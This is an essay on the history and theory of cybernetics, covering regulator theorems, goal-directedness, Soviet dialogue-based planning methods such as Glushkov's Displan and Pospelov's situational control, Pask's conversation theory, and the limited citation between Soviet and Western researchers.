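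Suppose a room warms by one degree per step when its furnace is on and cools at the same rate when the furnace is off. The thermostat switches off when the room reaches 22 degrees and on again when it reaches 20. Once this cycle is running, the thermostat is "on" only at 20 or 21 degrees and "off" only at 21 or 22. The observer can therefore interpret "on" as the belief that the room is at 20 or 21, and "off" as the belief that it is at 21 or 22. These beliefs change correctly with each new reading, and both imply that the goal is being met.

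Virgo and colleagues proved that such an interpretation exists for every successful regulator, whether or not it observes all of its environment, and whether it regulates a room or its own body. It exists even for a doorstop, which has only one state and therefore a single belief that never changes. They accept this and call the doorstop's model trivial, in contrast to a detective's, which changes with every clue. This answers the old counterexamples, but it also means that learning a system has a model in this sense gives no reason to expect a useful one. The observer also chooses the goal, and another observer could choose a different good set for the same machine.

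### Model, goal or neither

A controller might contain a model of its environment or a description of the wanted result. It might instead contain only a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation, that works as if it had one or both. A weather forecast is a model with no wanted result, and the dial on a thermostat specifies a wanted temperature without any model of the house. A long enough list of instructions could match the behaviour of a system that has both. Anokhin's acceptor is hard to place partly because it combines a prediction with a wanted result.

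| Theorem | What the controller does well | Does it need a model of the environment? | Does it need its own description of the wanted result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conant and Ashby | Keeps the outcome predictable, without needless randomness | No, only one action per state | No |
| Wentworth | Decides optimally on many tasks with the smallest memory | Yes, of the present state | No, the task comes later from outside |
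| Richens and Everitt | Copes with many changes to its environment | Its decisions must contain the information for a causal one | No, the proof takes the aim as known |
| Richens and colleagues | Reaches many goals of several steps | Its policy must contain the information for one | No, each goal is an instruction |
| Yamin and colleagues | Acts well in several environments without being told which | Its memory must separate those that need different actions | No, each goal is an instruction |
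| Virgo and colleagues | Stays within a good set | Only in an observer's interpretation | Only in an observer's interpretation |

A policy can contain information about the environment without the agent consulting a model of it. A table listing the right action for every goal and every history would satisfy the 2025 theorem of Richens and colleagues, and an outsider could calculate the probabilities from it, but the agent would only look up its next move. Richens and colleagues acknowledge this limit. The table would be enormous because, as Cifuentes notes, the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their length. That is a good practical reason to expect a capable machine to store something more compact, but it isn't part of the proof.

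None of the theorems shows that a controller has a goal of its own, so any measure of goal-directedness needs further evidence. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that behaviour alone cannot reveal both the model and the goal without further assumptions, because many combinations of model and goal produce the same behaviour. Someone who takes an umbrella out under a clear sky may expect rain and want to stay dry, or expect sun and want shade. An observer can work out what the person expects only by knowing what they want, and vice versa.

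## What happens when people and machines settle the goal in dialogue?

Asking people about their goal is the quickest way to learn it, and it can also change the goal. Someone carrying an umbrella under a clear sky may say they want shade, then leave the umbrella behind on hearing that the path runs through a wood. In the 1970s and 1980s, several Soviet groups worked on methods for people and a computer to settle goals, constraints and decisions step by step. These methods are best grouped under the name dialogue control. Gordon Pask had already reached a related idea in Britain through his work on teaching machines and light shows.

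### Why the computer was only a tool

In dialogue control, the computer calculates consequences and points out conflicts, and people make the choices. This division of labour suited the Soviet view of the computer as a tool. Kirtchik finds two arguments for that view throughout the Soviet literature. One was that computers only rearrange existing patterns, while people create new ideas. The other was that human thinking is social, a product of the shared activity of countless generations, so a machine that imitates one person's reasoning leaves out most of what made that reasoning possible.

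Anatoly Dneprov, an engineer who wrote science fiction, made a case against machine thought in a 1961 story called "Game". The organiser of a congress fills a stadium with 1,400 young mathematicians, who pass ones and zeros to each other for a few hours according to fixed rules. Afterwards they learn that they have translated a short phrase from Portuguese into Russian. None of them knew they were translating, and the organiser concludes that machines cannot think. The American philosopher John Searle published a very similar argument, the "Chinese room", in 1980.

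The story shows that no single mathematician understood the phrase. It is weaker evidence that the stadium as a whole didn't understand it, because a group can do things that none of its members can. Tsetlin's voters reached the right total without any of them storing it. In the same year as Dneprov's story, Kolmogorov argued more generally that a system of very many elements, each acting purely "arithmetically", can acquire new properties.

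The social argument holds up better, at least as advice about where to look for goals. The Marxist philosopher Evald Ilyenkov held that the problem of "man and machine" is a problem about relations between people, with the machine in the middle. Germogen Pospelov applied this idea to chess in 1985, describing a tournament with a computer as a tournament between programmers. It is fair to say that the programmers were the ones who wanted to win, but crediting them with finding the winning move is less convincing, since a good program can beat the people who wrote it.

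Soviet researchers also had a practical reason to think of computers as tools. They had to persuade the Academy of Sciences and the government to fund AI, and the government wanted to manage the economy better. Kirtchik argues that Soviet AI therefore focused on coordination and control, while American researchers focused on how an individual reasons. A machine with its own goals would not have helped a planning ministry, which already had many conflicting goals.

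### Tractors and lorries

Glushkov worked out the most explicit method for handling such conflicts. Mar'yanovich, Petrosyan and Raspopov (1978), in *Dialogue method in directed imitative simulation*, cite his 1974 preprint on solving optimization problems by dialogue. He gave a compact account in *Systemwise Optimization* (1980) and another for Western readers in *On Systems Optimization* (1981), which he first prepared for an Oxford conference on river pollution.

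Ordinary optimization needs a fixed set of permitted solutions and a single quantity to maximize or minimize. Glushkov thought that economic planning and engineering design often have neither. Planners want several things at once, and no formula agreed beforehand can reduce them to one number. The set of permitted solutions also changes, because much of a planner's work is finding ways round the limits.

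Suppose a ministry plans the yearly output of tractors, *x*₁, and lorries, *x*₂, both in thousands. There is enough steel for 12 thousand vehicles, and the tractor factory can assemble 8 thousand tractors. The limits are therefore

x₁ + x₂ ≤ 12

x₁ ≤ 8

The planners at the top, who work with what Glushkov calls the highest-level model, first say that they would like 10 thousand tractors and 5 thousand lorries, or (10, 5). The computer checks this against the limits. There is enough steel for only 12 thousand of the 15 thousand vehicles, and the factory can build only 8 thousand of the 10 thousand tractors.

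A penalty function combines these misses into one number. In Glushkov's definition, this is usually the largest weighted miss, with all weights positive, and it is zero when the wish satisfies every limit. If both weights are 1, the penalty here starts at 3. The managers responsible for the violated limits then look for ways to move them, considering only changes that lower the penalty.

| Who decides | Steel limit | Tractor limit | Wish | Misses | Penalty |
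|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top planners state the wish | 12 | 8 | (10, 5) | 3 and 2 | 3 |
| Steel managers find more steel | 14 | 8 | (10, 5) | 1 and 2 | 2 |
| Factory managers extend the assembly line | 14 | 10 | (10, 5) | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| Top planners lower the wish | 14 | 10 | (9, 5) | 0 and 0 | 0 |

After the factory extends its line, nobody can suggest another change that helps. The problem then goes back to the top planners, who give up a thousand tractors.

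This is a feedback loop with an unusual feature. The misses act as error signals, as in a thermostat, and the managers correct them by changing what is possible. When they run out of corrections, the reference value itself gives way. A thermostat built on the same plan would turn up the furnace, then look for someone to insulate the loft, and finally ask the householder to accept 19 degrees. (Modern "assistance games", in which a machine helps a person whose goal it has to infer, usually assume that the goal stays put.)

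Adding the misses together would have given penalties of 5, 3, 1 and 0, with the same four steps. But the two rules would have disagreed if the factory managers had spoken first and offered to extend their line while the steel was still 3 short. The sum would have fallen from 5 to 3, but the largest miss would have stayed at 3, so the offer would not yet have lowered the penalty under Glushkov's rule. That is reasonable for a factory, because a plan that lacks steel fails however long the assembly line is.

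It can also hide options. If nobody could find more steel, the largest miss would never fall, and the top planners would have to cut the wish with the tractor limit still at 8. They might settle on (8, 4) without noticing that a longer assembly line would have allowed (10, 2), which uses the same steel. Glushkov's final stage gives them another chance to notice. Once the wish is feasible, the planners can try to improve on it, and if a limit that someone could still move gets in the way, they can reopen bargaining over that limit.

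The penalty doesn't determine which compromise is best either. At the last step, (10, 4) would have done as well as (9, 5), since both bring the penalty to zero. The planners still had to decide whether the country should go short of tractors or lorries, which was presumably the question they cared about most.

Glushkov's oddest instruction is that, if the first wish is feasible, the top planners should usually raise it until it breaks some of the limits. If they had asked for (7, 4), which is feasible, an ordinary optimizer would instead have looked for the best point within the limits. An impossible request shows which limits matter before anyone spends effort on moving them.

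He gives two reasons for not working out the final limits at the start. First, much of the work would be wasted, because most of the limits that planners could revise will turn out not to matter. Second, the limits depend on each other, so no single set is the most generous. For example, if the longer tractor line takes floor space from the lorry shop, the factory can make more tractors than before but fewer lorries, so neither the old set of permitted plans nor the new one contains the other.

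### Displan

Glushkov built the method into a planning system called Displan, short for "dialogue system of planning". In Displan, the wish is a list of net outputs, which are what is left for people to use after industry has consumed its share. Suppose each tonne of steel takes half a tonne of coal to make, and each tonne of coal takes a tenth of a tonne of steel. To end up with 90 tonnes of steel and 50 of coal, the country must produce 100 tonnes of each, because the mines use 10 tonnes of steel and the steelworks use 50 tonnes of coal. The net outputs determine the gross outputs, so planners can debate the net outputs and have the computer calculate the gross ones.

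Most of what is known about how Displan was used comes from people who want to revive it. Glushkova and Karpets (2017), in a chapter of *Кибернетика и демократическое управление экономикой* (Cybernetics and Democratic Management of the Economy), write that one working version handled up to 1,200 items and 100 resources, and that Ukraine's republic-level management system adopted it. Planners worked on the largest shortages first, until these were no larger than the rest, as they would under a penalty based on the largest miss. Anyone proposing a change had to name a concrete measure and the people who would carry it out. When new data arrived, the system recalculated the plan at once.

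Glushkova and Karpets add that by 1990 computers did about 90 per cent of the planning calculations in Ukraine. That figure covers automation in general, and a ministry can automate its calculations without letting anyone negotiate the goal. A better test would compare plans made with and without Displan by the shortages they left and the time they took, but Glushkova and Karpets offer no such comparison.

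Glushkova and Karpets are franker about why Displan did not spread. Ministries used statistics and planning indicators that did not match, and data links were unreliable. Officials were used to managing by telephone and avoiding personal responsibility, which would have been harder under a system that recorded who had promised what. In the end, they say, the country's leaders halted its introduction. Displan was to have been the core of a larger system for automating state planning, and *The Failure of Automated System of Planning Calculations* (2022) attributes that system's failure to a "theoretical and methodological mistake" by the State Planning Committee. The two explanations are compatible, and either would have been enough to stop Displan.

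### The maze and the seaport

Glushkov's planners have to express what they want in numbers. Dmitry Pospelov, who was influenced by Tsetlin's work, dealt with systems such as seaports, where people cannot be expected to do even that.

Pospelov and the psychologist Veniamin Pushkin started by objecting to the General Problem Solver, an American program by Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw. The program compared the present state of a problem with the desired one and chose an operation that would reduce the difference. Pospelov and Pushkin called this the maze model, in which the program picks the most promising corridor at every junction of a maze that somebody else has built. They argued in their book *Thinking and Automata* (1972) that real problems seldom come with a ready-made set of options.

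Suppose a grain ship reaches a port where every berth is full. A program that searches only through the berths can find which one will be free soonest and schedule the ship to wait. An experienced dispatcher might think of unloading the grain into barges while the ship lies at anchor, an option the program could not find because it is not a berth.

Their alternative was the giromat, a machine named after one in a novel by Stanisław Lem. The giromat would store a model of its surroundings and use it to construct the maze to the goal. In this example, it would need to know that grain pours, that barges float alongside ships, and that a berth is only a means of getting grain ashore. Pospelov wrote in 1969 that giving a machine such an internal description of the outside world was the only way to extend its ability to solve creative problems. In *Artificial intelligence*, an article on Pospelov's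 life and work, Tarasov (2020) counts the giromat among the forerunners of today's theory of software agents.

The criticism of the General Problem Solver is fair, but it also applies to the giromat at the level of goals, because the giromat makes its own options and still receives its goal from someone else. If the port should have turned the grain ship away because the silos were infested, a giromat told to unload the ship would search for better ways to unload it.

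Chess is an awkward test of the maze objection. Members of the Academy's AI programme refused to count Kaissa, the Soviet program that won the first world computer chess championship, as artificial intelligence, because it searched through moves without trying to think like a player. The former world champion Mikhail Botvinnik spent decades on a program modelled on a master's thinking, but Kirtchik reports that it never became a competitive player. The rules of chess supply all the options, however, so Kaissa's success shows that searching a maze works very well when the maze is complete. It doesn't answer the objection in the case of the seaport.

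Situational control, Pospelov's method for seaports, relies on having far fewer possible decisions than situations. A port with 20 berths, each free or occupied, has more than a million possible patterns of occupation, even ignoring cargo and weather. For one arriving ship, the dispatcher can choose one of the 20 berths or make the ship wait, which gives perhaps 21 possible decisions. The task is then to sort the million situations into 21 classes.

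In the scheme described in Pospelov's 1986 book, an analyser first receives a description of the current situation and determines whether action is needed. If so, a classifier assigns the situation to one or more classes, each linked to a decision. When several decisions fit, another part of the system extrapolates their effects, and the system picks the most promising one. If it cannot tell them apart, it either chooses at random among actions too minor to do much harm or takes no action.

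The descriptions are in a restricted language close to the dispatchers' own. A berth may be described as "very far" from the silo, or "neither far nor close", instead of by its distance in metres. Pospelov developed what he called pseudo-physical logics for reasoning with such words. If berth 5 is very far from the silo and berth 6 is next to berth 5, the system can conclude without a map that berth 6 is far from the silo. A dispatcher can follow this reasoning and object to it much more easily than a page of equations.

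Pushkin had studied how railway dispatchers think, and the classes in situational control come largely from what experienced people say they would do. The port's goal enters the system through these judgements. If the dispatchers always send refrigerated cargo to the front of the queue, the rules will favour it too, even though nobody has said that the goal is to prevent spoilage. This is a sensible way to capture a purpose that people can act on but can't define. However, it also copies the dispatchers' bad habits, and because nobody has written the purpose down, an outsider can't check the rules against it.

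Kirtchik mentions some applications, or at least trials, in management, industry and medical diagnosis, but judges that Soviet AI remained more speculative than American AI.

### Professional language, or a menu

Other Soviet researchers worked on dialogue systems for narrower jobs. Kuznetsov (1976), in *Logical mechanisms of learning dialog systems*, mathematically described systems that could learn to hold an active dialogue with a person. Arlazarov and Filip'ev (1977), in *An interactive system for planning and decision making*, fitted an interactive planner into a larger system for processing economic data. Vladimir Arlazarov had also helped write Kaissa, so some of the people whom the AI programme excluded were working on dialogue too.

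The same goes for DISPUT, a system for scheduling and managing transport. One of its four designers was Alexey Chervonenkis, who became famous for his work with Vladimir Vapnik on the statistics of learning and was also outside the Academy's AI bodies. *A dialog data retrieval system for scheduling and management of transportation systems* (1981), by Belen'kii, Mikulich, Naidenova and Chervonenkis, describes tools that let a scheduler question the database in the natural language of the profession. This is the purest form of the Soviet idea of the computer as a tool, because the scheduler decides what to do about the data and never has to give the machine a goal.

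The best evidence on whether users wanted systems like DISPUT comes from Victor Briabrin of the Academy's computing centre in Moscow, who had experience with systems that answered questions in ordinary language. He reported in *Adaptive Dialogue* that the share of users who preferred real natural language was "rather small". The programs that analysed the sentences were slow, cumbersome and hard to move from one computer to another.

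Briabrin's replacement system for small computers relied mostly on menus and questions. Each dialogue passed through a series of states, in which the system offered the user a choice, asked for a value or fetched one from another program. It could still accept a sentence such as one about NATO defence ministers meeting in the capital of France on 18 October. It would turn this into a record of a meeting, with slots for participants, place and date, and fill "participants" with politicians who held the post of defence minister in a country on its list of NATO members.

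A menu is like a small maze that somebody else has built. Briabrin let users change the menus and questions by storing them as objects that users could alter or add to. Users could also lead the dialogue or let the system lead. Someone who found that none of the options fitted could write a new one, if they had the time and knew how. This is a more practical response to Pospelov's objection than the giromat, because the person at the terminal supplies the missing option.

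### Pask: goals that a system can talk about

In all these Soviet methods, the people have the goals and use the dialogue to work them out. Pask thought we could learn something about what a goal is from dialogue. In *The Meaning of Cybernetics in the Behavioural Sciences* (1969), he proposed extending the meaning of "goal" by distinguishing taciturn systems from language-oriented ones.

A taciturn system, such as a homing torpedo, has a goal fixed in advance and cannot discuss it. An observer has to guess the goal, perhaps by watching what the torpedo steers towards, or ask the person who built it. A language-oriented system, such as a person, can accept a new goal from anyone who speaks its language and can describe its goals in that language. A builder's apprentice told to fetch a ladder can take on the goal, ask what the ladder is for, and suggest scaffolding instead.

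A thermostat accepts instructions in a thin sense, since anyone can give it a new goal by turning the dial. But it can only receive a number. It cannot describe the goal in any other way, or respond to a request to make the room comfortable for a sick child. Pask's own machines were mostly taciturn too. SAKI, his keyboard trainer of the 1950s, adapted closely to each trainee, speeding up its exercises and dimming its hints as the typist improved. But the goal of fast and accurate typing was built in, and trainees had no way to ask the machine to teach something else.

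Pask also held that the observer supplies a system's purpose. This is clearest in taciturn systems. A householder may say that a thermostat is there to keep the family comfortable, while a landlord may say it is there to stop the pipes freezing. Both describe the same device correctly, but each adds their own interests. In Virgo and colleagues' theorem, an observer likewise chooses the "good set" that a regulator is supposed to stay in.

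Pask thought an observer could enter the account by stating either a purpose for the system or a purpose of their own. Later writers made the second way central to second-order cybernetics, their name for the study of systems that include the observer. Ranulph Glanville argues in *The purpose of cybernetics* that goal and purpose "must be radically reconsidered" once cybernetics takes this circularity seriously.

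Some reconsideration is right, but it can go too far. Observers can choose which purpose to attribute to a machine, but the machine's behavior determines how well that purpose predicts what it will do. Someone who decides that the torpedo is trying to reach the open sea will wrongly expect it to turn away from the ship. The householder and the landlord can both be right only because a room at 18 degrees serves both their purposes. If the landlord turns the dial down to 8 degrees for the winter, the room will no longer serve the householder's purpose, which shows that the two descriptions were never equivalent.

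A different difficulty with a language-oriented system is that its statements may be wrong. The apprentice may say "yes, I see" and fetch a stepladder when the job needed a ladder that reaches the roof. Pask's later work on learning offers a useful remedy called teachback. The learner must explain the topic back to the teacher, and show how to arrive at it, before either counts it as understood. The same check works for goals. Suppose a port manager asks for the harbour to be clear by Friday, and the assistant explains back that this means towing every ship out to the anchorage. The manager, who wanted the ships unloaded, discovers the misunderstanding before the assistant acts on it.

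Teachback catches honest misunderstandings. It does much less against someone who can give the right explanation and intends to do something else.

### Who can steer the dialogue

| | Who may change the goal | What the other people contribute | How someone could steer the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glushkov's method | The planners at the top | Changes to the limits | Choosing the weights, or concealing what is possible |
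| Situational control | The managers and experts whose judgements define the classes | Descriptions of situations | Choosing the vocabulary and the examples |
| Pask's language-oriented systems | Anyone who shares the language | Goals and explanations of them | Controlling which contributions get a response |

Pask's arrangement looks the most equal and Glushkov's the least. In Glushkov's, managers can move limits, but only the planners at the top can change the desired outcome. The people who will drive the tractors have no part in the dialogue. When the penalty reaches zero, the plan is feasible, but nobody has to have agreed to it.

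Glushkov does not say who sets the weights. If those at the top do, the weights give them a less visible form of control. In the tractor example, doubling the weight on assembly capacity would turn misses of 3 and 2 into 3 and 4, so the factory managers would have to act first and the steel managers could wait. A participant who saw only the resulting list of priorities might mistake it for a fact about the economy.

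The managers have some power because they know things that the planners don't. Suppose the steel managers could have raised their limit to 15 but admitted only to 14. With 15, the original wish of (10, 5) would have been feasible, and the planners would have had no reason to lower it. Soviet managers had good reason to hide spare capacity, since a factory that revealed it could expect a higher target the following year. Glushkov's habit of starting from an impossible wish strengthens this incentive, because if every concession leads to a harder request, managers are safest saying that the limit cannot move.

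In situational control, the choice of vocabulary strongly affects the system's decisions. If the language used to describe a port has words for cargo and berths but none for how long a crew has been awake, no rule can take tiredness into account, and no dispatcher can object in terms the system will accept. Pospelov wanted to stay close to the users' own language, which gives those users some protection, but a vocabulary taken from dispatchers may do little to protect the dockers.

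Pask wanted the controller to have much less authority. In *The Architectural Relevance of Cybernetics* (1969), he described the controller in a well-designed building as "an odd mixture of catalyst, crutch, memory and arbiter". He thought the architect should leave the building's goal partly open and let it develop between the building and the people in it. But a system that responds to people also shapes them. Musicolour pushed musicians towards novelty by ceasing to respond when they repeated themselves, and whoever set how much repetition triggered this influenced the music. In the 1960s Pask led the cybernetics committee for the Fun Palace, an arts centre planned for London but never built. His diagram of its control system labels visitors "unmodified people" on entry and "modified people" on exit.

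A musician who disliked being modified could stop playing. This freedom to leave is the main safeguard in Pask's conversations, and a factory manager under a state plan did not have it. One of Glushkov's design principles, as Glushkova and Zhabin report in the same 2017 volume, was that the head of a factory or ministry must personally direct the making of its management system. Officials could ignore a system that lacked this backing, but if it had the backing, they would be bargaining through a machine that their superior had commissioned. Glushkov seems to have seen that a computer network could end up serving whoever was already in power. He did not sign the 1980 draft of OGAS because, according to Glushkova and Zhabin, its purpose had shrunk to supplying the existing authorities with information.

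Glushkov's forecasting method, which was to supply Displan with possible plans, has the most deliberate protection against a dominant voice. Specialists say which problems would have to be solved before a given one, and how long the work would take after that. Their answers become questions for other specialists, and the forecast grows into a tree with several routes to the same end. In another chapter of that volume, Zhabin notes that experts tend to defer to authority, and that anonymity can prevent this. An unknown engineer's estimate then counts for as much as an academician's. Drawing in a great many experts also improves the forecast. Most of them never see the upper levels of the tree, so the goal at the top can't sway them, but they can't question it either.

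## Why did the two schools cite each other so little?

Nobody seems to have published a count of citations between the two schools, so the belief that they ignored each other rests mostly on impressions. Judging by a few central works, that belief seems about half right. Soviet cyberneticians knew the main Western books well from the mid-1950s, but most Western cyberneticians knew much less about Anokhin, Bernstein or Tsetlin.

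### Who read whom

The 1943 paper about purpose has no reference list, so the absence of Soviet names from it means little. *Cybernetics* mentions Russians, but they are mostly mathematicians. Wiener acknowledges that some of his ideas connect with earlier work by Kolmogorov, and adds that he had done much of his own work before he heard of Kolmogorov's. The Russian physiologist he discusses is Pavlov.

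Gordon Pask was better informed about Soviet work. In his 1969 paper on cybernetics and the behavioural sciences, he named Anokhin, Glushkov, the physiologist Napalkov and Nikolai Amosov, a heart surgeon in Kiev who also built models of the mind. In 1975 Zilov presented Anokhin's theory at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis near Vienna, which Eastern and Western countries had founded together in 1972.

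Soviet authors drew on Western work far more than Western authors drew on Soviet work. According to Peters, the 1955 article by Kitov, Lyapunov and Sobolev based its theory almost exclusively on Wiener's book. Soviet publishers soon brought out Russian editions of Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* and of *Plans and the Structure of Behavior*, the book that proposed the TOTE unit. English readers had to wait until 1967 for a collection of Bernstein's papers, and until 1974 for Anokhin's main book, *Biology and Neurophysiology of the Conditioned Reflex*.

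| Work | First published | Translated | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiener, *Cybernetics* | 1948 | Into Russian by 1959 | About 10 |
| Ashby, *An Introduction to Cybernetics* | 1956 | Into Russian in 1959 | 3 |
| Miller, Galanter and Pribram, *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* | 1960 | Into Russian in 1965 | 5 |
| Bernstein, collected papers | 1935 onwards | Into English in 1967 | 32 for the oldest |
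| Anokhin, *Biology and Neurophysiology of the Conditioned Reflex* | 1968 | Into English in 1974 | 6 |

The full delay for Anokhin was longer than six years, because he had first published on feedback in 1935. He caused some of that delay himself by not publishing the book in Russian until he was seventy.

The Americans who followed Soviet cybernetics most closely were probably government analysts, who wrote memoranda, so their interest seldom showed up in the reference lists of journals. John Ford, a Russian specialist at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), wrote several alarming reports on Soviet cybernetics, though he also later became president of the American Society for Cybernetics. According to Peters, Ford was discussing the danger with President Kennedy's senior advisers one evening in 1962 when news arrived of Soviet missiles in Cuba. The administration later reviewed Soviet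 cybernetics and decided that it was not an urgent threat.

### The campaign against cybernetics

Before 1955 a Soviet author could hardly cite Wiener with approval. In 1950 the journalist Boris Agapov mocked the American press for its excitement over "thinking machines" and described Wiener as an old, fleshy unknown who smoked cigars. Research libraries then removed *Cybernetics* from general circulation. A 1951 volume called cyberneticists "semanticists-cannibals". In 1953 an author writing as "Materialist" attacked the field in *Voprosy filosofii* (Questions of Philosophy), and in 1954 a philosophical dictionary called it a "reactionary pseudoscience".

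Historians disagree about how harshly Soviet critics treated cybernetics. Gerovitch describes a categorical rejection. Peters thinks cybernetics got the normal treatment for an American idea, and milder treatment than some. Soviet critics also attacked classical genetics, relativity and quantum mechanics. Stalin seems to have known little or nothing about cybernetics, and the information theorist Ilia Novik remembered its critics as writing with "indifference and even fatigue".

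Krushanov (2021), in *Towards the history of cybernetics in the USSR*, doubts that Soviet philosophers persecuted cybernetics at all. He argues that when Stalin died in 1953 the Party's leaders were too busy fighting for power to order a campaign, and he thinks the new editor of *Voprosy filosofii* probably printed Materialist's article to mark his own arrival. He also repeats a rumour from an anonymous source that the dictionary entry, the best-known insult to cybernetics, was written by a deputy of Sergei Lebedev, who designed the first Soviet computer.

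Krushanov's argument about 1953 does not cover the attacks of 1950 to 1952, when Stalin was alive and libraries had already taken Wiener's book off the shelves. The rumour is weak evidence. But Krushanov is right that Materialist's article had no visible consequences, and Peters's history of the 1955 defence fits a half-hearted campaign better than a determined one.

That defence began when Kitov, an army engineer, found Wiener's book in the restricted collection of a design bureau, in 1952 according to Peters or 1951 according to Cosmonaut's *Soviet Cybernetics* (2022). He decided that it was serious science and took it to Lyapunov, his former teacher. They recruited Sobolev, whose work on the atomic bomb made him hard to attack. In 1952, before publishing Materialist's attack, the editors of *Voprosy filosofii* agreed to print the three men's defence of cybernetics if the Communist Party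 gave permission. Party officials agreed that the official attitude had to change, but wanted public lectures first. Kitov and Lyapunov spent two years giving them.

The campaign therefore explains why Soviet authors began citing Wiener perhaps five to seven years late. It cannot explain why Western authors, who didn't need the Party's permission, didn't cite Anokhin or Bernstein.

A different campaign did more to keep Western scientists from learning about Anokhin. In the summer of 1950, two years after Wiener's *Cybernetics* was published, the Soviet academies held a joint session on Pavlov's teaching, where speakers accused Anokhin of revising it. Sherstnev (2021), in *P. K. Anokhin's answer to E. A. Asratyan's review*, records that Anokhin lost the directorship of his institute and went to teach at a medical school in Ryazan, a provincial city. For the next few years, Western scientists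 who asked what Soviet physiologists thought would have heard about Pavlov rather than Anokhin.

### Russian ancestors

The three mathematicians defended cybernetics partly by making it sound less American. They quoted only one line from Wiener, that information is neither matter nor energy and that materialism has to allow for it, and they presented him as a critic of capitalism. They also suggested that reactionaries abroad had spread a false picture of cybernetics to slow down Soviet science, which made Soviet critics of cybernetics look as if foreign enemies had fooled them.

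The philosopher Ernest Kolman went further in an article in the same journal. He had made his name by denouncing mathematicians for their politics, which made his support valuable. According to Peters, Kolman gave cybernetics a long history in which Russian and Soviet scientists did much of the preparatory work. Of the more recent figures in that history, Peters counts only two who worked west of Berlin, Wiener and the Chicago-based Russian émigré Nikolai Rashevsky.

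This gave Soviet scientists a reason to claim home-grown origins, but it did not require them to leave Wiener out. Kolman devoted four paragraphs to him, and the other article relied on him as the founder of cybernetics. *Betrothal and Betrayal* (Peters, 2008) attributes part of Wiener's appeal to the promise that his science would help centralised states and military industries make sense of a chaotic world. Soviet writers usually solved this by adding Russian names to Wiener's.

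Soviet control engineers had a less political reason for paying little attention to Wiener. Krushanov writes that they had studied automatic regulators for years, and that most of them saw Wiener's "science of control" as a foreign version of what they already had. He thinks foreign work on machinery was unlikely to surprise them.

### Did Wiener concede priority to Anokhin?

Anokhin's pupils hold that Wiener had a particular reason to cite their teacher, because Anokhin had described feedback first. The claim goes back to the crossed-nerve experiments in Gorky. In one, by Konstantin Sudakov's account, Anokhin's group joined the nerve that moves a dog's foreleg to one that serves breathing, after which the dog's paw "could breathe". Five or six months later, the dogs' functions were back to normal. This work gave Anokhin the idea of reverse afferentation, or feedback about an action's result.

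Sudakov puts this twelve years ahead of Wiener, which is right if one counts from 1935 to 1947, when Wiener coined the word "cybernetics". But Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow published their account of feedback in 1943, which reduces the lead to eight years.

Physiologists before Anokhin had also noticed such signals. Sechenov and Ilya Tsion both noted them in the nineteenth century, and Tsion helped discover a nerve that carries signals from near the heart and lowers blood pressure. In England, Charles Sherrington had studied the signals that muscles send back to the nervous system. Anokhin added the idea of a signal about whether the whole act had succeeded.

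According to Sudakov, Wiener visited Anokhin's department in Moscow in the early 1960s and acknowledged that Anokhin was the first to apply the concept of feedback to living organisms. Yumatov (2019), in *Pyotr Kuzmich Anokhin*, writes that Wiener "confessed" that the theory of functional systems was twelve years ahead of cybernetics. Sudakov and Yumatov were both Anokhin's pupils. In Sudakov's account, Wiener conceded only the one idea and Sudakov calculated the twelve years himself, so the story seems to have been exaggerated as it was retold.

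The two pupils, Sudakov and Yumatov, cite no letter, recording or witness, and no statement by Wiener seems to be in print. He had a good opportunity to make one in the 1961 second edition of *Cybernetics*, which had a new preface and two new chapters, but neither pupil points to an acknowledgement there.

The visit is easy to believe. Wiener came to the Soviet Union in June 1960, and the International Federation of Automatic Control opened its first congress in Moscow on the 27th. Peters compares his welcome to that of a prophet coming home. If Anokhin told him that he had written about return signals in 1935, Wiener might well have replied, out of politeness, that Anokhin was first. He had been just as ready to acknowledge Kolmogorov. But the reply would settle very little, because the evidence for the date is Anokhin's publication, not what Wiener said twenty-five years later.

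The claim was disputed in the Soviet Union too. Sherstnev reports that when Anokhin's book was being considered for the Lenin Prize, the Pavlovian physiologist Asratyan reviewed it and questioned Anokhin's priority on feedback and systems. Asratyan had been among Anokhin's accusers in 1950, so he was hardly neutral, but neither are the pupils who tell the story about Wiener. Anokhin won the prize in 1972. In 1950, having anticipated Wiener would have linked Anokhin to what was seen as an American pseudoscience, but ten years later it was an honour.

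### Independent discovery or borrowing?

Although Anokhin described feedback first, Wiener's group appears to have discovered it independently. There is no sign that they had access to his work, or of any peculiar detail in both accounts that would suggest borrowing. Anokhin had published in Russian, in a provincial city, and Wiener's route to feedback through anti-aircraft guns is well documented. The two accounts share only the general idea of a signal that returns to the system that acted. Wiener's group had nothing like Anokhin's acceptor of action results, and his 1935 account did not analyze, as they did, how delayed or excessive correction makes a system oscillate.

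A weaker case concerns Aleksandr Bogdanov, a Bolshevik philosopher who began publishing a general science of organisation in 1913. Peters says that Wiener may have seen it in translation in the 1920s or 1930s, but no one can show that he did.

Soviet researchers certainly borrowed from Western ones, and mostly admitted it. The 1955 article took its theory from Wiener and changed some of the labels, turning his "feedback mechanism" into "the theory of feedback". Later Soviet work is harder to classify. Bernstein drew his loop with a comparator in the 1950s, when similar engineering diagrams were already circulating, so he may have found the idea himself and taken the drawing from others. The same doubt applies to the general systems theory Anokhin developed in his last years.

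### Mathematics travelled easily

Language, secrecy and travel restrictions must each have contributed to Western neglect of Soviet cybernetics, but they don't fully explain it. Kitov worked for the Ministry of Defence, and Soviet scientists needed official permission to go abroad. Yet Western engineers eagerly adopted Soviet control theory, which faced the same obstacles.

Aleksandr Lyapunov, a mathematician of the tsarist period, showed in 1892 how to prove that a system will settle down without solving its equations. His method is to find a quantity that behaves like energy, which is positive everywhere except at the resting point and falls whenever the system moves. A marble rolling in a bowl, for example, loses energy to friction until it stops at the bottom, and we can know this without calculating its path. In 1960 Rudolf Kalman and John Bertram set out the method for American control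 engineers, and Kalman spoke at the Moscow congress that year.

Lev Pontryagin's group in Moscow worked on finding the best control when the available force is limited. Their maximum principle is a condition that the best control must meet at every moment. Suppose a cart must travel 100 metres and stop as soon as possible, and can speed up or slow down by at most 2 metres per second each second. The principle implies full acceleration for the first half of the distance and full braking for the second, which takes about 14 seconds. Pontryagin and his colleagues published their book in 1961, and an English edition followed in 1962.

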